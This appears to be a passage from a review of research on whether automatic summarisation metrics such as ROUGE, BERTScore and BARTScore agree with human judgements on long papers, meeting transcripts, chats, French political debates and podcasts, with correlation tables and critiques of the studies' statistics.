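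The highest correlations are also somewhat inflated, because Wu and colleagues tried 48 combinations (six ways of choosing text at eight lengths) and reported the best for each set of ratings. Someone with new documents and no human ratings wouldn't know which combination to pick. But luck in choosing a setting can't explain the advantage of selection at 512 tokens, which is large and appears on both collections.

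Selection helped less with relevance on GovReport. GPT-4's correlation with human ratings was 0.12 when it was given the whole document and at most 0.38 with selected sentences, while ROUGE-1 reached 0.53 on the same summaries. The annotators judged relevance against the reference, which was available to ROUGE but not to GPT-4, so these results don't show that ROUGE is better at identifying important content. On arXiv, GPT-4 still did much better than ROUGE-1, with a best correlation of 0.63 compared with 0.29.

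### Searching the source sentence by sentence

Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *LongDocFACTScore*, applied selection to BARTScore, the metric that estimates how probable a summary is given another text. Their method works as follows:

1. Split the source and the summary into sentences and compute an embedding for each sentence.
2. For each summary sentence, find the three source sentences with the most similar embeddings.
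3. Add the sentence before and the sentence after to each of the three, which gives three short passages.
4. Compute the BARTScore of the summary sentence given each passage and keep the highest.
5. Average these highest scores over all sentences in the summary.

If the candidate has *J* sentences *c<sub>j</sub>*, and *q<sub>jk</sub>* is the *k*-th passage found for sentence *j*, the score is

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\max_{k\in\{1,2,3\}}\text{BARTScore}(q_{jk}\rightarrow c_j)$$

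To test the method, Bishop and colleagues had three summarisers write summaries of 15 PubMed articles and 15 arXiv papers. Three experts per collection then judged whether sentences sampled from the summaries followed from the source. The researchers also used LongEval, an existing set of ratings for 40 PubMed summaries. The table gives Kendall correlations with the ratings of factual consistency.

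| Metric | PubMed, 45 summaries | arXiv, 45 summaries | LongEval, 40 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| BERTScore | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| BARTScore | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| LongDocFACTScore | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

ROUGE-2 and BERTScore look better here than in Koh and colleagues' consistency results, but the figures aren't comparable because Bishop and colleagues compared each summary with the source instead of a reference. In this set-up, ROUGE-2 mainly rewards copied phrases, which are usually true. It could also match phrases from anywhere in the article, while BERTScore with a 512-token window would have covered about 16% of an average PubMed article and 8% of an average arXiv paper. ROUGE-2 did better on both PubMed sets and BERTScore did better on arXiv, but the data don't show which is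 better, because with so few summaries, chance alone can produce a Kendall correlation of about 0.2 in either direction.

Wu and colleagues scored the same 40 PubMed summaries from LongEval against references, and BERTScore's Spearman correlation was 0.49. Kendall values tend to be about a third lower, so the equivalent Kendall correlation is roughly 0.33. When Bishop and colleagues scored the summaries against the articles, the Kendall correlation was 0.18. One plausible reason for the difference is that a reference fits into BERTScore's input window much better than an article does.

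LongDocFACTScore had the highest correlation on all three sets, but its large lead on the first two may come partly from how Bishop and colleagues collected the ratings. They used sentence embeddings, as the metric does, to find the two source passages most similar to each summary sentence, and showed the experts only those passages. If the search missed relevant evidence, both the experts and the metric would have missed it. The LongEval annotators considered the whole article, and on that set the metric's lead over ROUGE-2 was only 0.03.

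Even so, BARTScore does seem to work better with short, relevant passages. Over the two new collections combined, its correlation was 0.44 when it used the truncated source, 0.61 with three passages per sentence and 0.58 with every passage in the document. Searching for relevant passages first was also over 15 times faster than scoring them all. On short news articles, where truncation matters little, this method and plain BARTScore performed about equally well, as expected if the gain comes from handling length.

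*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) reports, however, that BARTScore did poorly on three long-document collections even though it received retrieved passages and the summaries were human-written and undamaged. The paper attributes this to the way evidence for one summary sentence may be scattered over distant parts of the source.

### Do the results hold for newer summaries?

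*LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reuses Koh and colleagues' ratings but calculates agreement differently. It scores the summaries against the source documents and appears to average the scores for each of the twelve summarisers before calculating Kendall correlations, which would make this a system-level test.

| Metric | Relevance, arXiv | Relevance, GovReport | Consistency, arXiv | Consistency, GovReport |
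|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.39 | −0.06 |
| BERTScore | 0.15 | −0.46 | 0.52 | −0.46 |

ROUGE's correlations with relevance are all positive and moderate, so Nguyen and colleagues overstate its problems when they write that metrics based on word overlap "fail catastrophically" on long documents. The clear failure is BERTScore on GovReport, where the summarisers that people preferred tended to get lower scores. Truncation could explain part of this. If BERTScore used only the first 510 tokens of each report, it would favour the summarisers that also used only the beginning, and those wrote less relevant summaries.

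(The paper gives the average length of these documents as about 27,000 words, but this is probably a count of characters. Wu and colleagues counted 5,723 tokens per document for the arXiv sample and 8,553 for GovReport.)

*LLM-ReSum* also includes new ratings for patents, another kind of formal text. ROUGE-1 ranked the summarisers in nearly the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.80 for accuracy. This is consistent with Koh and colleagues' explanation, but with only six summarisers, a correlation of 0.80 is not statistically significant.

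The studies above tested ROUGE and BERTScore on older summarisers. Those in Koh and colleagues' data date from 2022, and the newest in the patent study was GPT-3.5. *LCFO* (Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing recent ones. It covers 252 documents of about 5,000 words each, including court opinions, scientific articles, stories and some television transcripts. Human writers and three language models summarised each document at 5%, 10% and 20% of its length. Annotators then rated each summary overall from 0 to 10 without seeing a reference. Each cell in the table gives the average ROUGE-L score, then the average human rating.

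| Summariser | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.33 / 7.25 | 0.39 / 7.50 | 0.45 / 7.52 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 0.38 / 6.27 | 0.43 / 6.42 | 0.47 / 6.32 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.38 / 6.32 | 0.43 / 6.63 | 0.47 / 6.60 |
| Human writers | – / 6.61 | – / 7.44 | – / 7.78 |

People rated GPT-4o-mini highest of the three models at every length, but it had the lowest ROUGE-L score every time. Over the whole experiment, ROUGE-L's Spearman correlation with the overall ratings was 0.20 and not statistically significant, while an LLM judge's was 0.43.

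At the two shorter lengths, people even preferred GPT-4o-mini's summaries to the human-written references. When a candidate is better than its reference, differing from it no longer indicates a fault, and a higher ROUGE score may just mean that the candidate shares the reference's weaknesses. Costa-jussà and colleagues question whether it is still useful to have people write short reference summaries of long documents.

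This result is weaker for ROUGE than the relevance correlations in Koh and colleagues' 2022 study, but the two studies differ in more than the age of the models. *LCFO* used overall ratings without references, several less formal kinds of text, and ROUGE-L, which was the weakest version of ROUGE for relevance in the 2022 study. It didn't test BERTScore. Separating these causes would require repeating the 2022 design with current models, scoring the summaries against references with both metrics and asking people to judge relevance from the source.

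## Evidence from meetings

On long papers and reports, ROUGE-1 agreed weakly to moderately with ratings of relevance. Meeting transcripts can be just as long, but they also have several speakers, disfluencies and often speech recognition errors. Early studies tested extractive summaries, because most systems at the time copied utterances from the transcript. *Automatic Speech Summarisation* (Rezazadegan, Berkovsky and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 110 studies published up to July 2018, 99 of which used extractive methods. Studies since 2021 have tested abstractive summaries.

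### Six research meetings in 2005

*Evaluating Automatic Summaries of Meeting Recordings* (Murray, Renals and colleagues, 2005) tested whether ROUGE could replace human judges for meetings, as it seemed to for news. The study used six research meetings from the ICSI collection, each with three or four human summaries, and four automatic methods that each selected 10% of a meeting's utterances.

Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) picks utterances that resemble the meeting as a whole but differ from those already picked. Latent semantic analysis (LSA) finds patterns of words that tend to occur together and picks the utterances that best represent each pattern. The other two methods were trained classifiers that used the speaker's pitch, loudness and timing, along with how distinctive the words were. One also used a score from LSA.

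For each meeting, five judges spent up to 20 minutes with a human-written abstract, the transcript and the audio. They then rated how far they agreed with statements about each summary. The table gives the average ratings for two of the statements, on summaries made from manual transcripts and from ASR output. A high rating is good for "important points" and bad for "unnecessary information".

| Method | Important points, manual | Important points, ASR | Unnecessary information, manual | Unnecessary information, ASR |
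|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 5.03 | 3.53 | 4.70 | 5.37 |
| Classifier with LSA score | 4.83 | 3.50 | 5.00 | 5.33 |
| MMR | 4.67 | 3.73 | 5.83 | 6.00 |
| LSA | 4.53 | 4.13 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

On manual transcripts, the judges rated the plain classifier best on all six statements about content. But LSA, whose summaries they found the most repetitive and most padded, had the highest ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L scores on every meeting. MMR came close behind, and both scored significantly higher than the classifiers.

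On manual transcripts, ROUGE-1 did not correlate significantly with the ratings for important points. On ASR transcripts, Spearman's rho was 0.50, and over both sets it was 0.39. These figures must come from pooling individual summaries from all six meetings, because a correlation of 0.50 over four averages could not be statistically significant.

ROUGE-1 also tended to be higher for summaries that the judges rated as redundant or full of unnecessary information. Murray and colleagues found this hard to interpret, since ROUGE doesn't measure redundancy. One possible explanation is length, because the summaries all had the same share of utterances but not necessarily the same number of words. When Liu and Liu later studied the same six meetings, their automatic summaries contained about 5% of the utterances but 16% of the words, so the systems favoured long utterances. If LSA and MMR did this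 more than the classifiers, their summaries would have contained more matching words and more unnecessary information.

### What recognition errors changed

The table suggests that the 0.50 on ASR output reflects a change in the judges' ranking rather than ROUGE working better. On ASR transcripts, the judges rated LSA best for important points and MMR second, the same order as their ROUGE scores. The plain classifier's rating fell by 1.5 points, while LSA's fell by only 0.4.

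The reason seems to be that LSA and MMR tended to select utterances with fewer recognition errors. The word error rate was 36% to 50% across the six meetings, but only 24% to 40% in the summaries. The methods with the highest ROUGE scores thus happened to be the least affected by recognition errors. With other summarisers, these errors could just as well have lowered the correlation.

Murray and colleagues also found that ROUGE scores fell very little when the summaries came from ASR output. The judges also saw little loss of quality in the LSA summaries, but they saw a large loss in the classifier's summaries that the ROUGE scores hardly reflected. An extract with a few wrong words still shares most of its words with the reference, even if the errors make it hard to follow.

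### Removing disfluencies and labelling speakers

Liu and Liu suspected that ROUGE had done badly because Murray and colleagues applied it to speech without adjustment. They used only manual transcripts to keep out speech recognition errors. They had 36 human summaries, six per meeting, and 24 summaries by four systems, all extractive. They scored each human summary against the other five for the same meeting. They scored each system summary against five human summaries at a time and averaged the scores over the six possible sets of five.

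The human summarisers often chose different utterances. Their agreement, measured by kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance), ranged from 0.11 to 0.35 across meetings. An automatic summary could therefore contain a reasonable selection of utterances and still overlap little with any one reference.

Five computer science students rated the summaries on nine statements, which Liu and Liu grouped under structure, coverage, relevance and redundancy. Structure is whether a summary follows the flow of the discussion and gives each topic and speaker a fair share of the space. Coverage is whether it includes the important points and would help someone who wants to know what the meeting was about. Each summary had one version with disfluencies and one without, making 120 texts. Each student rated 24 of them, so each text had only one rater and the study can't measure agreement between raters.

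Liu and Liu took the speaker labels from the recording channels, since each participant had a separate one. They joined the speaker's identifier to every word, so "chip" from speaker A became something like "A_chip".

The table gives Spearman correlations between ROUGE and the ratings.

| Summaries | Metric and input | Average | Structure | Coverage | Relevance | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
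| Human | ROUGE-1, original | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.20 |
| Human | ROUGE-SU4, original | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| Human | ROUGE-SU4, disfluencies removed | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.19 | −0.16 |
| Human | ROUGE-SU4, disfluencies removed, speakers labelled | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.12 | −0.09 |
| System | ROUGE-1, original | −0.07 | −0.02 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.02 |
| System | ROUGE-SU4, original | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.15 | 0.14 |
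| System | ROUGE-SU4, disfluencies removed | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.19 | −0.02 | −0.07 |
| System | ROUGE-SU4, disfluencies removed, speakers labelled | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.21 |

Coverage is the quality ROUGE should reflect best. For human summaries, ROUGE-SU4 correlated somewhat with coverage (0.38). For system summaries, which are what people use ROUGE to score, ROUGE-SU4's correlation was 0.01 and ROUGE-1's was −0.17.

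For the system summaries, removing disfluencies raised ROUGE's correlations with the ratings for structure and coverage to about 0.2, but the average stayed at 0.08 because the correlation with redundancy fell. The improvement may not come from ROUGE alone, since the students rated the cleaned texts separately and the ratings changed along with the scores. Liu and Liu suggest that cleaning made the system summaries easier for people to judge and for ROUGE to score.

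The test of speaker labels is easier to interpret, since only the input to ROUGE changed. The average correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.14, almost entirely because the correlation with redundancy rose from −0.07 to 0.21. The correlations with structure and coverage fell slightly, so labels didn't make ROUGE any better at identifying summaries that covered the meeting. Liu and Liu call the overall improvement significant, but with 24 system summaries it could easily be chance.

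These results are sometimes applied too widely. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of evaluation metrics, cites them as evidence about abstractive meeting summaries, although they come entirely from extractive ones.

### Which errors lower the score

A single correlation with overall quality doesn't show which mistakes a metric detects. In *What's under the hood*, Kirstein and colleagues approached the question through errors. They took 35 meetings from QMSum and had five models summarise each one. Four graduate students then marked whether each summary contained any of eight types of error:

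- missing information: an important point is absent or lacks detail
- redundancy: the summary repeats words or content
- wrong references: it credits a statement or action to the wrong person, or to nobody
- incorrect reasoning: it draws a conclusion that the discussion doesn't support
- hallucination: it includes something that the meeting didn't, or misrepresents what happened
- incoherence: its sentences don't fit together logically
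- linguistic inaccuracy: its wording is wrong, unclear or ungrammatical
- structural disorganisation: it presents events in the wrong order

The correlations between errors and metric scores use only the 35 summaries by LED, a long-text summariser that the researchers had trained further on QMSum. An error counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, so a negative correlation is desirable: summaries with the error tend to score lower. Kirstein and colleagues say that a metric "masks" an error when the correlation is near zero or positive, so the term covers both overlooking an error and rewarding it. By that definition, about a third of the metric-error pairs in their study showed masking.

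Later in 2024, Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp repeated the analysis in *Is my Meeting Summary Good?*, using 170 QMSum summaries by LED, two similar models, GPT-3.5 and Phi-3. They dropped the category for incorrect reasoning, added one for irrelevance and adjusted some definitions. The table gives both sets of correlations, with asterisks marking p ≤ 0.05.

| Error | ROUGE-1, 35 summaries | ROUGE-1, 170 | ROUGE-L, 35 | ROUGE-L, 170 | BERTScore, 35 | BERTScore, 170 |
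|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | −0.40* | 0.01 | −0.29 | 0.07 | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| Redundancy | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.26* | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Wrong references | −0.07 | 0.06 | −0.04 | 0.19* | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Incorrect reasoning | −0.18 | – | −0.21 | – | −0.06 | – |
| Hallucination | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.19* | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Incoherence | −0.30 | −0.02 | −0.21 | 0.08 | −0.02 | −0.15 |
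| Linguistic inaccuracy | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.24* |
| Structural disorganisation | −0.41* | 0.09 | −0.46* | 0.23* | −0.26 | 0.08 |
| Irrelevance | – | −0.23* | – | −0.20* | – | −0.32* |

In the smaller study, ROUGE-1 seemed to detect omissions, but it didn't reflect how serious they were (its correlation with the students' severity ratings was 0.07). This may be because nearly every 70-word summary of a 9,000-word meeting leaves out something important. If so, the −0.40 correlation depends on the few summaries that omitted nothing important.

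The correlation with structural disorganisation is odder. Kirstein and colleagues suggest that rearranging the content breaks up matching word sequences. That could explain the results for ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, but ROUGE-1 ignores word order, so the disorganised summaries must also have differed in the words they used, perhaps because models that put events in the wrong order tend to make other errors too.

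Neither result held in the larger set. ROUGE-1's correlation with missing information went from −0.40 to 0.01, and ROUGE-L's with disorganisation went from −0.46 to 0.23, so the disorganised summaries scored slightly higher. The mix of models may be responsible. In the first study, the researchers trained LED and the two similar models on QMSum's reference summaries, but not the general-purpose language models. If the same is true of the larger set, the trained models would match the references' style and so score higher on ROUGE. They also make some kinds of error more often. Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp note that repetition, incoherence and poor language are less common in summaries by large language models. Pooling the models would then make ROUGE scores appear to rise with those errors, even if summaries with more errors scored lower within each model.

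The BERTScore results also differ between the two studies. The first found no significant correlation with any error, but in the larger one, summaries with irrelevant content scored lower, and scores fell as the problem became more serious (Spearman correlation −0.44). This makes sense because irrelevant content lowers precision. The result for linguistic inaccuracy is less convincing, because BERTScore was lower when such errors were present but barely correlated with their severity (0.05).

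Neither ROUGE nor BERTScore showed a notable correlation in the right direction with hallucinations or wrong references in either study. This agrees with the worked examples, in which swapping speakers barely changed either score. The evidence on wrong references is limited, however, because LED rarely made that mistake.

### Minutes and the closest reference

Minutes are longer than QMSum's short, single-paragraph summaries and usually come as bullet points. AutoMin is a series of shared tasks, held in 2021, 2023 and 2025, in which research teams submit systems that write minutes from transcripts. Its main English test set consists of project meetings from ELITR, many of which have several sets of human-written minutes.

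In *Team Hitachi @ AutoMin 2021*, Yamaguchi, Morio and colleagues (2021) report that their minutes received the highest human rating for adequacy (how well the minutes cover the main topics), 4.25 out of 5 against an average of 2.81. Their ROUGE-1 score was only 0.217, close to the average of 0.203 and well below the top score of 0.282.

Across all teams' minutes, the correlation between ROUGE-1 and adequacy was 0.54 when Yamaguchi and colleagues averaged the score over the reference minutes, and 0.72 when they used only the closest reference. ROUGE-2 rose from 0.50 to 0.58, and ROUGE-L from 0.48 to 0.55. The closest-reference figures cover only meetings with more than two references, so part of the rise may come from the different set of meetings. Yamaguchi and colleagues don't say which type of correlation coefficient they used.

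Their explanation is that a meeting can have several good sets of minutes that hardly resemble each other. One annotator may organise the minutes around decisions and another around who reported what. Good minutes of one type will match one reference well and the others badly, so averaging the scores penalises them. *References Matter* found that averaging over references ranks summarisers more stably than taking the maximum, but people may still disagree with a stable ranking.

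### Ranking systems and judging single minutes

In 2023, the annotators rated the minutes against the transcript, without seeing the reference. This is a harder and fairer test of the metrics than asking people to look for the reference's ideas, which makes some agreement likely because the ratings and the metrics then depend on the same text. The annotators rated GPT-4's minutes as more adequate than the human ones.

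The organisers averaged each system's scores over all project meetings and checked whether the metrics ordered pairs of systems as the annotators did. The seven systems formed 21 pairs. For adequacy, ROUGE-1 matched the annotators' order on 18 pairs, ROUGE-L on 13 and BERTScore on 12. Guessing would match about half.

Agreement was much lower for individual meetings. In *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge*, Shinde, Besacier and colleagues (2025) correlated the metric scores with human ratings meeting by meeting, using the 2023 ratings because the organisers had no money for new ones. BARTScore, used with a reference, had the highest Pearson correlation with adequacy and relevance, at about 0.5. ROUGE-1 followed at about 0.3, and the others, including BERTScore, were lower. ROUGE-1 was therefore useful for ranking the systems but a poor measure of the quality of an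 individual meeting's minutes.

The correlation of 0.3 for these minutes is close to what Koh and colleagues found between ROUGE-1 and relevance for arXiv papers. The ratings differ too much for a close comparison, but there is no sign here that ROUGE-1 is much less valid for long spoken inputs than for long written ones.

BERTScore's low correlation may be partly due to truncation. The ELITR reference minutes average 429 words, or about 560 tokens, and GPT-4's minutes from 2023 average 495 words, or about 640 tokens. Replacing people's names with codes such as "[PERSON14]" probably adds more tokens. Shinde and colleagues used the standard bert-score program. If they kept its default model, which has a 510-token limit, many of the scores were computed without the last items in the minutes. Even so, BERTScore correlated at about 0.89 with ROUGE-1, so it added little information beyond ROUGE-1.

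BARTScore's lead is also less secure because its scores changed substantially when the organisers recalculated the 2023 results in 2025. The new BARTScores correlated with the old ones at only 0.63 for the project meetings and −0.69 for sessions of the European Parliament. For BERTScore, the correlation for the parliamentary sessions was 0.79. ROUGE changed only slightly, because of how special characters such as emojis were handled.

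LLM judges also performed poorly. The GPT-4 judge that Shinde and colleagues had planned to use as their official measure correlated at 0.17 with adequacy, and *CREAM* (2024) reports low agreement between LLM judges and people on meeting summaries.

### Minutes from the wrong meeting

While preparing the European Parliament data, Shinde and colleagues noticed that some of GPT-4's minutes from 2023 belonged to other meetings. They checked 91 meetings by hand and found 45 mismatches. These provide an unplanned test of the metrics, since a usable metric should score mismatched minutes much lower than minutes that match their meeting.

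| Metric | Minutes of another meeting | Minutes of the right meeting |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| BERTScore | 0.12 | 0.26 |

Every metric scored the mismatched minutes significantly lower on average. Length may explain part of the gap, because the correct minutes include GPT-4's 2025 output, which was about two and a half times as long as its 2023 output. Minutes of a completely different session still got more than half the ROUGE-1 score of correct ones, presumably because parliamentary minutes share much routine language.

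The metrics could also pick out a system that had largely failed. One team's models in 2025 produced only 36 to 78 words per project meeting on average and scored 0.07 to 0.10 on ROUGE-1. Scores differed little among reasonable systems. Eight of the nine systems from 2023 had average ROUGE-1 scores between 0.37 and 0.44 on these meetings, while annotators' adequacy ratings ranged from about 2.9 to 4.6 out of 5. *What's Wrong?* (2024), which used language models to find and correct errors in meeting summaries, relied on an LLM judge and human checks because ROUGE and BERTScore were too similar across versions of its correction method to interpret.

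## Evidence from chats, debates, medical consultations and podcasts

Messenger chats are short and typed, unlike meetings, so truncation and speech recognition errors can't affect the scores. That makes chats the best place to test whether conversational format alone affects the metrics' validity.

### Chats and news side by side

Gliwa and colleagues compared summaries of news and chats directly when they introduced SAMSum in 2019. Two linguists rated 100 machine summaries of news articles and 150 of chats. (The paper's running text swaps these numbers, but its table and p-values fit the numbers given here.) A summary got 1 if it was understandable and gave a brief overview, 0 if it had only part of the relevant information or some mistakes, and −1 if it was poor, irrelevant or made no sense.

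| | News | Chats |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 0.18 | −0.50 |
| Average ROUGE-1 | 39.8 | 43.5 |
| Correlation of ratings with ROUGE-1 (Pearson) | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Correlation with ROUGE-2 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Correlation with ROUGE-L | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Agreement between the linguists (weighted kappa) | 0.37 | 0.51 |

The chat summaries scored higher on ROUGE even though the linguists thought they were much worse. Here too, scores from different datasets aren't comparable. The chat scores may be higher partly because SAMSum's references are short and name the speakers, and nearly any summary of a chat will contain those names.

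ROUGE did better within each kind of text. Average ROUGE-1 ranked the sample's two news models in the same order as the linguists did, and did the same for its three chat models. The chat models' average ROUGE-1 scores were 48.6, 42.2 and 39.8, and the linguists' average ratings were −0.33, −0.55 and −0.63. ROUGE scores for individual summaries could still be badly wrong, as with the false one about Maya and Randolph.

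The correlations in the table are for individual summaries. They are lower for chats than for news, though with samples of this size the difference could be due to chance. The linguists agreed with each other more on chats than on news, so noisy ratings don't explain the difference. Part of the reason may be that many chat summaries were rated near the bottom of the scale, which leaves less variation for a metric to match. The median rating for chats was −0.5, and for one of the three models it was −1, the lowest possible.

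### What happens when some systems copy

Gao and Wan tested many more summarisers in 2022, with separate ratings for four qualities. They had 14 summaries of each of 100 SAMSum chats: 11 from abstractive neural models, two from simple programs that copy three utterances, and the human reference. Each cell in the table gives the system-level Pearson correlation, then the summary-level one.

| Metric | Relevance | Consistency | Coherence | Fluency |
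|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.40 / 0.30 | 0.42 / 0.33 | 0.59 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.27 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.41 / 0.30 | 0.41 / 0.32 | 0.47 / 0.26 | 0.43 / 0.22 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.37 / 0.27 | 0.39 / 0.30 | 0.57 / 0.32 | 0.54 / 0.27 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.11 / 0.10 | 0.57 / 0.37 | 0.50 / 0.31 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.46 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.38 | 0.43 / 0.21 | 0.42 / 0.20 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.27 / 0.22 | 0.28 / 0.24 | 0.53 / 0.31 | 0.48 / 0.27 |

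With only 14 sets of summaries, a system-level correlation must exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant, and no correlation for relevance or consistency does. BERTScore's recall did better than its F1 on relevance, as it had on image captions, but F1 did slightly better on long papers and reports.

ROUGE-1 agreed better with ratings of coherence than with ratings of relevance, which is odd because it ignores word order. The reason is clear from the averages for the different kinds of summary.

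| Summaries | Average relevance rating | Average ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Three longest utterances | 4.36 | 0.30 |
| First three utterances | 3.84 | 0.31 |
| Human reference | 4.21 | 1.00 |
| Nine pretrained models | 3.29–3.75 | 0.49–0.56 |
| Two earlier neural models | 1.65 and 2.29 | 0.33 and 0.36 |

Summaries made by copying each chat's three longest utterances received the highest relevance rating and the lowest ROUGE-1 score. The chats average about eleven turns, so three long utterances usually contain most of what matters. But they are in the first person and in chat style, so they share few words with the reference summaries. The two earlier neural models scored higher on ROUGE-1, even though raters found their summaries far less relevant. The copied summaries were also the least coherent, so their low scores helped make ROUGE-1 look like a measure of coherence.

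Recalculating the system-level correlation between ROUGE-1 and relevance from the published averages shows how much depends on which summaries are in the comparison.

| Summaries included | Number of sets | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 14 | 0.40 |
| All except the reference | 13 | 0.24 |
| Abstractive models | 11 | 0.98 |
| Pretrained abstractive models | 9 | 0.84 |

Including the reference raises the published correlation because Gao and Wan scored the reference against itself, which guarantees a score of 1. Including the two copying programs lowers the correlation by much more. Without these three, ROUGE-1 ranks the models almost as the raters did, with a correlation of 0.98. That figure is high largely because of the wide gap between the two weak models and the other nine, so the correlation of 0.84 among those nine better shows how ROUGE-1 handles models of similar quality. The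 0.84 is only a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 0.97.

The same calculation for consistency gives 0.99 for the eleven models and 0.86 for the nine. The models that captured more of the key points also tended to make fewer errors, so ROUGE-1 can track consistency without detecting false statements. The published averages don't include BERTScore, so they can't show whether it improves in the same way. They also can't show how well either metric ranks abstractive summaries of a single chat.

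Copying from news articles carries no such penalty. In Gliwa and colleagues' tests, the first three sentences of an article scored 40.2 on ROUGE-1, more than all but one of the neural models. On chats, the best copying program scored 32.5 and the best model 45.4. Gao and Wan concluded that ROUGE works less well on dialogue than earlier research had found for news, but the penalty for copying may explain part of that difference. The penalty matters less now that most summarisers write their own sentences, but it would still affect a comparison between a language model and a tool that highlights key lines of a transcript.

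### French political debates

*FREDSum* (Rennard, Shang and colleagues, 2023) reports the highest correlations for any spoken source whose references are not in major doubt. Its dataset consists of French televised debates from 1974 to 2023. The researchers split 18 debates by topic into about 140 shorter ones, which average 2,600 words and 54 turns. Raters scored summaries of 50 of these from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness and readability. The table gives Pearson correlations.

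| Metric | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.53 |

Rennard and colleagues don't say whether they calculated these correlations from individual summaries or from each system's average scores, or which summaries they included. Each of the 50 debates had eight rated summaries, five by people and three by models. The models were BARThez (a French version of BART), Open Assistant (an open chatbot with 30 billion parameters) and the May 2023 version of ChatGPT. The correlations can't come from the average scores of these three models alone, because the published averages give 0.99 for BERTScore and informativeness, not 0.69. The researchers most likely pooled the 150 individual machine summaries.

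If so, large differences between the models account for much of the agreement. BARThez averaged 1.30 for informativeness, Open Assistant 2.54 and ChatGPT 3.87. Raters found invented content in 48 of the 50 BARThez summaries, 40 of Open Assistant's and 19 of ChatGPT's. A metric that gave every ChatGPT summary the same score and every BARThez summary a lower one would correlate well with these ratings, even though it couldn't distinguish good ChatGPT summaries from bad ones.

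The size of the gap was also hard to see in the scores. BARThez had a BERTScore of 69.7 and ChatGPT 75.3. Rennard and colleagues remark that BARThez looked fairly competitive on the metrics, although people judged its summaries much worse. The researchers computed BERTScore using multilingual BERT without rescaling, which keeps the scores within a narrow range.

Debates are also easier than most conversation. The speakers prepare, hesitate little and keep to the moderator's topic, and people transcribed these debates by hand. Each debate had three abstractive references, and the researchers kept the best match. A typical reference has about 239 words, so it should fit within BERTScore's window. These results show that speech doesn't have to produce low correlations, but they are weak evidence of how the metrics perform on an unplanned conversation with an automatic transcript and one reference.

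### Podcasts and their weak references

Podcast transcripts are much longer, averaging about 6,400 words, and good reference summaries for them are hard to find. *TREC 2020 Podcasts Track Overview* (2021) describes a shared task in which teams summarised Spotify podcasts. There were no purpose-written summaries, so the organisers used the creators' published episode descriptions as the references. These descriptions can contain advertisements and links, and some creators never meant them as summaries.

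NIST assessors rated the summaries by how well they would help someone decide whether to listen. An excellent summary counted 4, a good one 2, a fair one 1 and a bad one 0. They also rated the creators' descriptions of 179 episodes and found only 71 good or excellent. The descriptions averaged 1.45. Nine of the 22 submitted systems scored higher than that, and the best averaged 2.04.

ROUGE-L scores computed against these references had a Pearson correlation of 0.28 with the ratings of individual summaries. Manakul and Gales (2022), in *Podcast Summary Assessment*, reanalysed ratings of 19 of the systems and got very different figures for ROUGE-L, using Spearman correlation.

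| Systems included | System level | Summary level |
|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| 16 abstractive systems | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| Seven best systems | −0.28 | – |

As with ROUGE-1 and the AutoMin minutes, how closely ROUGE-L agreed with people depended on whether the same set of ratings was used to compare systems or individual summaries. It could separate good systems from bad ones on average, even with poor references, but agreed only weakly with people on individual summaries.

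It also couldn't rank the leading systems. A correlation of −0.28 over seven systems is no evidence of a reversed ranking, but it offers no support for using ROUGE-L to choose between them. The track's results include a clear example. A system from the University of Central Florida had ROUGE-L precision of 0.267 and recall of 0.220, against 0.235 and 0.224 for the best system, from Cambridge. Precision favoured the Florida system and recall was almost equal, but the assessors gave it 1.64 and the Cambridge system 2.04. (Manakul and Gales took part in the track with the Cambridge systems.)

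Including systems that copy raised the correlations for podcasts but lowered them for chats. The assessors rated between 83% and 97% of each copying system's podcast summaries as fair or bad, and ROUGE-L also scored them low. A few copied lines can contain the gist of a short chat, but rarely of a whole podcast. Evaluating copying systems together with systems that write their own summaries can therefore make ROUGE look better or worse than it is, depending on whether readers like the extracts.

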